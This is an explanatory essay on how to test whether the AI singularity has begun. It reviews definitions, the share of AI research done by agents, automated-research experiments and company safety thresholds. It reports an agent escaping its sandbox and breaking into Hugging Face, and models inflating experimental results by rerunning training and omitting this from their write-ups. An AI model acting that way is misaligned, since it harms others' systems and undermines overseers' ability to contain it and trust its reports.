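# How would we know the AI singularity has begun? The tests proposed after Sam Altman's July 2026 claim

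## What Altman claimed, and what "singularity" can mean

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a supposed point after which AI drives change too fast for people to predict or control. Most writers have placed it in the future. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment". He was speaking informally, in a seventy-minute episode about how to start a startup (Morse's *Sam Altman*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the remark for *Fortune* two days later in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) includes more of the interview, in which Altman recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment over lunch "in a very not-serious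 way" and said he expected the result to be "hugely positive".

The remark carried extra weight because of an incident OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. An agent, which is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps, had escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it during a test. It had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

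Altman also spoke about the singularity before and after the July interview, and his statements over eighteen months are inconsistent. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. The singularity lies further in.) In the spring of 2026 Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, told him on stage that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, which made that day the 119th. Altman replied that it did feel as if "we are somehow in the takeoff", and that day 119 was a reasonable enough guess that he would not fight (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026). On 6 December 2026 he said on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz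 (a16z) that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

If these statements are taken literally, the singularity began in January, was under way in July and was still ahead in December, even though AI models had improved throughout. One explanation is loose wording. Collison's date was half a joke, and the "like" in Altman's July sentence suggests that he was not offering a definition. Another is that Altman used the word differently in the two podcasts. In December he was talking about models "much smarter than people" and what might go wrong if someone started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He said that governments would need to limit how far such models surpass people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that he found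 this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". A singularity of that kind could well be ahead even if the gradual one described in the 2025 essay had started. The July remark is too short to show which he meant.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now heads a rival AI company, worded his claim differently, writing "We are in the Singularity" on X. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, a Chinese report on both men's claims, dates that post to three days before Altman's statement and lists the events Musk was responding to. AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about polynomial maps, and an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. The report also lists progress on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the discovery of many unknown software flaws by a project at the AI company Anthropic, and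 the Hugging Face break-in. These feats are impressive, but the list doesn't measure how fast AI is improving or how much of the work people still do. Whether it supports Musk's claim depends on what he meant by "singularity".

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that "we're standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that it is approaching but gives very little indication of how far away it is. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Musk repeated his own claim that August, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things", which is a weaker condition than most definitions of the singularity set.

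### The vocabulary of the dispute

Adam Shepherd asked in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* how anyone would know that the singularity had happened. Any answer depends on a few terms that the participants don't always use in the same way.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The boundary between them depends on which people the AI is compared with. Live Science describes AGI as human-level reasoning across any discipline, while the psychologist Gary Marcus requires an AGI to do as well as the best human experts, a much higher standard. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same model is AGI solely because they compare it with different people.

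*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human direction. The improvement could be in a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, or in the software and methods around them. Definitions differ on how much human involvement is allowed. Sanders defines the process as one that needs no human input, whereas Axios allows "minimal human guidance". Altman used the term more loosely still in 2025, when he called researchers' use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code entirely by itself.

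An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid rise in machine ability that recursive self-improvement might cause. *Past the event horizon* (Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, defines *takeoff*, the word Altman used in 2025 and again at Stripe, as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. AI researchers disagree about whether a takeoff would be slow or fast. Kahn took the title of Altman's essay to mean that Altman expects a slow takeoff, or at least a "slowish" one.

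It remains unclear what the July claim meant. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term and nobody but him had bothered to ask. He said the same of Altman's 2025 essay, and he was right, since it describes how a singularity would feel but never defines one. Marcus also pointed out that Musk had been making such statements since at least 2017, which makes it hard to treat the 2026 version as a response to that year's events.

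Journalists supplied their own definitions. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. ABC News described a technology that can improve itself, and Live Science described a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. Sanders wrote of AI that transcends human control and comprehension. Someone checking Altman's claim would look for different evidence under each definition.

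### What earlier writers meant

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In the AI case, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, the function is the rate of progress. A literal singularity of this kind requires faster than exponential growth. Suppose that each round of AI building AI doubles some measure of ability. If every round takes a year, ability after *n* years is 2ⁿ times what it was at the start. This growth is exponential, and ability is finite at every date. Now suppose that the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds together then take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years, so ability reaches infinity at a definite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, this would mean in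 practice that the formula had stopped describing the world and that people could no longer use it to predict what came next.

That loss of foresight is the oldest of the meanings, and it doesn't require a machine that thinks. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) traces the term to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Live Science credits the concept to von Neumann in the 1950s and describes it as a point beyond which humanity can neither predict nor control how technology evolves.

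Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added machine intelligence to the idea of the singularity in a 1993 essay. He forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes both predictions. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), read Vinge as describing a sequence in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, then begins to improve itself, and the resulting acceleration is so rapid that humans can no longer predict or control it.

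On that reading, Vinge's singularity has two causes and two effects, and an observer could test for any of them. They could test for loss of prediction by comparing informed people's forecasts with what then happened. The comparison needs a baseline, because people forecast technology badly long before AI, and a few surprises in a year prove little. Loss of control needs separate evidence, because an engineer may be able to switch off a model without knowing what it will do next, and a government might foresee a runaway process in some detail but be unable to stop it.

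The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, in a passage that Marcus quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

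The last step of Good's argument is less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. Riley Harris, summarising the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains that each round of improvement must leave the system better equipped for the next. Even that may not be enough. If the first round adds one unit of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units, even though each machine is better than its predecessor. An explosion requires the gains to hold up as the remaining problems get harder, and whether they do is a factual question that Good's definition cannot settle.

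Good's passage combines two conditions that can occur separately. His machine surpasses people at everything, including designing machines, but the feedback needs only the design skill. An AI that was poor at writing films or running a hospital could in principle still start an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at AI research. If people kept an AI away from that research, it might never start one, even if it matched the best people in every field. Good's singularity therefore requires separate tests of whether AI builds its successors and whether it equals the best humans in every field.

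Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did the most to popularise the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Quiggin, who reviewed the book that year, summarised its claim as that change in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology will accelerate until what it means to be human changes nearly instantaneously. The AI part of the claim relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that an AI will do everything a human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil scored his own past predictions at 86 percent and that some independent estimates were much lower.

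Kurzweil puts AGI sixteen years before the singularity, so even proof that AGI had arrived would not show that the singularity had. Testing for his accelerating change means measuring whether AI progress or economic growth is faster than before. Testing for his merger requires evidence about brains and the devices that connect them to computers, and Marcus is plainly right that no such merger has happened. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, went further in Live Science, accusing the promoters of deliberately confusing the AI singularity with both AGI and the uploading of human minds. The confusion is real, but it is older than the present companies and could have arisen without anyone intending it.

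### The gradual version

In his 2025 essay, Altman departs from all these writers. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back. In his account, new abilities astonish people and then become routine. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

Von Neumann and Vinge expected forecasting to fail, but Altman still forecast year by year, predicting systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. His statement that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived sounds like Good. But Good was writing about intellect, while Altman's support for the statement was that hundreds of millions of people relied on the product every day, which is a measure of reach. The essay is closest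 to Kurzweil, with its exponential curve and its remark that "the merge happens slowly", but it has no equivalent of his 2045 break. Quiroz-Gutierrez also contrasted Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's version, in which the change begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal.

Wallstreetcn reports that in July 2026 Altman repeated that progress is gradual rather than explosive, and also cited a two- to threefold rise in scientists' productivity. The same figure appears in the 2025 essay, so the report may have mixed material from the essay with the interview.

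A gradual singularity is hard to test because either visible change or the lack of it would seem to confirm it. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that people could take each new capability as another sign that the transformation had arrived. If daily life seems unchanged, that fits too, because the essay predicts that wonders will soon feel ordinary.

A gradual change can still be identified, though. Historians accept that the industrial revolution happened, even though it had no first day, because they can compare output and ways of working before and after it. Even Marcus, who rejects Altman's claim outright, doubts that there will ever be "a single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. A claim of gradual change should give a rate and a period instead of a date, and Altman's essay comes close to doing so. He wrote that if AI let researchers do a decade's worth of research in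 a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. An outsider with the right records could check whether that had happened. His forecast of novel insights in 2026 could also be checked, and it came true, since the results on the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures are new mathematics. Those results show that he judged the growth of AI's abilities well, but not that AI was improving itself or that anyone had lost the power to predict or control it.

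### Tests and verdicts

A test is a stated criterion with a threshold and a kind of evidence that could show it has not been met. A verdict is a judgement on whether AI has met the test at a given date. Altman and Musk announced verdicts and left others to propose the tests. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (TechCentral, 3 August) that two South African experts agreed on the test but not on the verdict. People who share a criterion may still disagree because they set different thresholds, trust different evidence, or are guessing at facts that only the AI companies hold. Better evidence can narrow such disagreements.

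Critics can agree that the singularity has not begun and still disagree about what would count as one. Marcus considered several meanings (growth beyond human control, merger with machines, a future nobody can foresee, a machine beyond any human) and answered no to each. Riemer and Peter, in Mapping Ignorance, looked for two features, self-improvement and intelligence beyond the human level, and found that the systems Altman sells have neither. Faisal Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, asked much the same two questions and also concluded that Altman was wrong about the moment, but his answers were more qualified. He wrote that machines had surpassed people in some narrow but increasingly important domains, and that a feedback loop was beginning to form, though humans still built, directed and gated it. Another year of progress could change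 Hoque's answer to yes without changing Riemer and Peter's, because he treats the two features as matters of degree and they treat them as matters of kind.

Hoque also observed that the people announcing the singularity, or its approach, are selling the technology. They may still be right, but their interest is a good reason to prefer criteria that outsiders can check. The criteria now under discussion cover six questions: whether AI builds its own successors without people, whether it has made AI progress measurably faster, whether it matches the best humans both at expert tasks and on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score AI systems), whether it has escaped human control, whether people can still predict what comes next, and whether the economy has changed pace.

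## Does AI build its own successors without people?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that designs a better machine, so the most direct test for one is whether AI now builds its own successors. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) makes this half of its test for a singularity: the system must improve itself "over and over again". In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the University of Cambridge, defines the singularity as the point at which AI transforms civilisation in ways people cannot control or predict. He names AI rapidly designing future generations of AI as the most likely route to that point, but his definition does not require it, so in principle he could accept a singularity without self-improvement. His assessment was "We aren't there yet."

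Anthropic and OpenAI both indicate that AI does not yet build its own successors without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that does this "fully autonomously", and says the company has not reached it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, six weeks after Altman's remark, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and acknowledges that the company does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. This contradicts Altman's remark if he meant that AI was already building its own successors.

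How much of the work people still do is disputed. Axios wrote in August that people select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. That is roughly right, but it leaves out the steps that people and machines now share.

### Who does each step

Developers first pre-train a model by fitting a network's weights to a large body of text. They then adjust it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much of the research at an AI company involves looking for changes to these stages that produce a better model. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided this work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. OpenAI used the six categories to classify the work its researchers hand over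 to agents.

People choose the questions. OpenAI states that its staff set the research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. That small fraction is weak evidence that people do the planning. A researcher can settle a month's work in one sentence, while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents did all of it. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals. Anthropic also supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of all the work, and that people spend most of their time on it. The Decoder, a news site, misread this as saying that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

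Both people and AI models come up with research ideas. One Anthropic employee said that people usually have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. But in an experiment the company published in April 2026, Claude agents also supplied the ideas. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

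Agents now write most of the code at Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder, treats this as the automation of "a major component of AI R&D". In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he adds that AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code too.

AI agents also run many of the experiments. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher were at their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had grown too. People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents do much better when someone has fixed the goal and the scoring method in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude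 Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't show how much faster real training would be.

The evidence is hardest to interpret for the step of judging results. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only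 about 20 percent of the time. A model like this would be useful as a second opinion, but to replace the researcher it would have to do well at both kinds of moment, since nobody knows in advance which kind they are in.

Finally, people allocate the computing power and decide what to train. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra, then its newest model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent in the following week, and researchers used most of the freed capacity for other models. Agents may have helped rearrange the jobs, but the company decided to restrict the experiments.

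Formal assessments fit this division of labour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates none of the GPT-5.6 models as reaching the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them, would enable fully automated AI research, though it said its measurements of the model were not robust. FutureSearch reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's threshold for automating machine-learning research as not reached.

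### A share of code is not a share of research

The figures for AI-written code sound like the most dramatic evidence that AI builds itself. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Other software firms were far behind. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a range of 70 to 90 percent in January, while the comparable figure from Microsoft, by then nine months old, was about 30 percent.

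AI could write most of a company's code without taking over most of the work people used to do. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer went from merging 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80 percent of the 800. The other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire 2024 output, so Claude might have replaced none of the earlier work. In practice, engineers are probably not typing more than before, because Claude's true share is above 80 percent and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. But some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

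Where AI does replace human coding, the rest of the job limits how much faster a project goes. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast, a relation known in computing as Amdahl's law. For example, if coding was half the job and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still be doing the other half. Anthropic has run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

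### Frozen weights and first days at work

Riemer and Peter argue that, however people and machines divide the work, a model cannot learn in use because its weights are fixed once its training ends. Even the break-in at Hugging Face did not change the weights of the model responsible. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data curated by people, tens of thousands of specialised chips and enormous amounts of energy. They accept that models help generate training data and write the software around them, but say that every such improvement is part of a loop that people started.

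The premise is correct for today's commercial models, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Good asked only for a machine that could design better machines, and a machine can do that without changing itself. Suppose that model A, with frozen weights, writes the training code, generates the data and starts the run that produces a better model, B, and that B then does the same for C. Ability rises with each generation, as Good described, although no model has altered its own weights. The disagreement depends on what "self" means, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the self is a single set of weights, Riemer and Peter are right by definition. If it is the whole line of models, frozen weights mean only that improvement comes in steps, at the pace of training runs.

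AI systems already carry out training runs of this kind on a small scale. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model called Luna from what The Decoder called a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Luna's 81-page system card does not mention it. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark whose results Epoch AI tracks, an agent has ten hours and one chip to improve a small model, choosing its own data and methods without human help. These cases show that a frozen model can train another one, but neither comes close to a pass. Luna is the lesser model, so Sol did not build its own successor, and people had decided to create Luna.

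Only Riemer and Peter's point about who starts the loop holds up, and it needs to be more precise, because someone who gave one instruction and got ten generations of better models would also have started a loop. It makes more sense to count the decisions people make along the way.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He told Business Insider, in remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that working with a current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This is a better objection than just noting that a model's weights are frozen, because researchers need to learn as they work. Much of what a researcher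 knows after six months on a problem is which approaches failed and why, and little of that gets written down.

A model can keep notes and read them at the start of each session, but so far notes seem to be a poor substitute for continual learning. When Epoch AI had agents play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, the agents struggled to learn from their own notes. Even a detailed strategy guide helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, leaving them well below the expert human score of 20. The models in that test, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest, and results from a card game may not apply to laboratory work. Good's mechanism does not strictly require continual learning, since each generation could train on the records of the last, but models would then learn from their work only at the next training run. Clark quotes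 the founders of Noeri, a company trying to remove this limit with systems that learn after deployment.

Jon Crowcroft objects that tools have always made better tools. Machinists used lathes to make parts for more accurate lathes, and engineers design each generation of computer chips on machines that contain the previous one. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, have produced most of the world's machine code for decades, yet nobody credits them with writing software. People remained part of these loops, which brought long, steady progress but no explosion. The objection shows that the singularity hasn't necessarily begun just because AI helps to build AI, but it doesn't establish that AI will remain a tool in this sense. The user of a lathe decides what to make, works out the design and judges the result, and the comparison weakens as machines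 take over those jobs. Researchers can measure how much of this work machines can do.

### Handing over a whole project

In two experiments in 2026, agents worked on a complete research problem on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could match a recent human invention it had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method, using 3,000 hours of chip time per model and no internet access. Epoch measured the results as a percentage of SDPO's gain, so a technique as good as SDPO would have scored 100 percent.

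Sol achieved 35 percent on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of elapsed time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating near-identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so anyone who repeats a useless method and keeps the best score will appear to have made progress. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average beat the true mean by about one and a half standard deviations. Both models recognised the problem in their transcripts and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol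 left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand. If models built their successors without people, nobody would do those checks, and each generation would inherit the errors of the one before.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished, and both appeared to have memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble implementing one they already had.

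One invention is weak evidence for a verdict, and the comparison is harsh on the models because SDPO is a human idea that worked. Many human teams would use up 3,000 hours of chip time and find nothing, so it would be fairer to compare the models with typical researchers under the same conditions. But successful ideas are the right standard for judging whether AI can do without people, because they move the field forward. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

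Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research questions that no program can score. The questions came from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, got six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for chips, and access to the open web. The human teams then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

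The engineering went better than the team had expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered that part of an advance survey had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to fix only one software fault. The agents' judgement was poor. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent's automated reviews ever recommended acceptance, and both agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

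The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on answers of their own, but this is unlikely to have changed the outcome. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have ruled them out before review, and the automated reviewers had found many of the same faults. Later results were similar. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November five models all fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's own everyday tasks, which include planning research projects.

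How much these failures matter depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work agents do best. If that is right, agents with poor research judgement could still produce much of a company's progress. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. Still, someone has to choose the score that agents try to raise, and notice when a higher score no longer means a better model. The reruns in Epoch's experiment are a small example of what happens without that supervision.

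### What would count as a pass

An AI system could pass this test if people gave it computing power and a general instruction to build a stronger model, and it did the research itself. It would choose what to try, design and run the experiments, judge the results, and train a successor that beats it on tests it neither wrote nor saw. The successor would then have to do the same, because one round might use up the easy improvements, which is the weakness David Thorstad found in Good's argument. People could still stop a run for safety reasons, since a veto adds nothing to the design, but the result would not count if they picked the winning idea or rescued a failing project.

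By December 2026, no company had reported that an AI had built its successor without people. Lesser results would show that a company was getting closer, such as a full score on Epoch's test with several different inventions, or a paper that the original authors would accept. OpenAI's milestones fall short of a pass. It says that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). It would still need some human input, and OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision.

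Other groups, several of them new, are pursuing the same goal. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs, Axios reports. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, has moved to OpenAI to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. These moves are good evidence that well-informed people expect self-improving AI to be possible. They also suggest that AI can't yet improve itself without people, since the founders are raising money to develop that ability.

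Outsiders might not learn straight away that an AI had passed this test. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted some of the evidence for this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

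A company might also keep people involved by choice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the hard part of automating AI research is doing it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", Kahn reports. A company that does this could have a model able to build its successor alone and still not meet the test, because its staff would be making decisions that the model could have made. Records of who does the work today would not reveal such a model, but experiments in which people step back, like those by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues, could.

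## Has AI made AI progress measurably faster?

AI could greatly speed up AI research even if people still chose every problem and judged every result. A test of whether AI has sped up progress is therefore easier to pass than a test of whether AI builds its successors alone. Passing it requires evidence that progress is faster now than before AI contributed much, and that AI caused the difference.

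### Thresholds written in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI had both set thresholds for this before Altman's remark in July, so neither could have chosen them to fit his claim. Anthropic's is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing the most serious risks from its models, whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In April, Anthropic had clarified its language about a doubled rate after readers found the earlier version unclear.

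The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to cross the threshold on a forecast. That suits a warning system, which should go off early, but an announcement from the company doesn't by itself show that progress has already doubled.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company would have to sustain that pace, about four weeks per generational improvement, for several months.

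The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how a superhuman research scientist would differ from a model that already beats people at narrow research tasks. This is a fair complaint about the first sign. The second sign is clearer because anyone with the dates could check it, though someone would have to decide what counts as a generation. The essay adds that OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. METR has since measured the research abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which partly fills this gap.

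The thresholds differ widely. Anthropic's is two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, and OpenAI's Critical level is five. Altman's own example of an obviously different rate is a decade's research in a year, which would be ten.

### How faster research can speed itself up

A short equation shows when AI's help with research would make progress accelerate. Let *A* be the level of AI software, for instance the ability that a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then

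d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*l*

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent *l* measures how much extra effort helps. If *l* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *R*^*l*/*A*^*b*, so without more effort, growth slows as software improves.

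While people supply the effort, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI supplies all of it and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(*l*−*b*), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b*−*l*) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get shorter if *l* is greater than *b* and longer if *l* is less than *b*. If *l* = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling times are as follows.

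| Value of *b* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In the middle row, growth is exponential. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. This is a numerical example of Thorstad's objection to Good.

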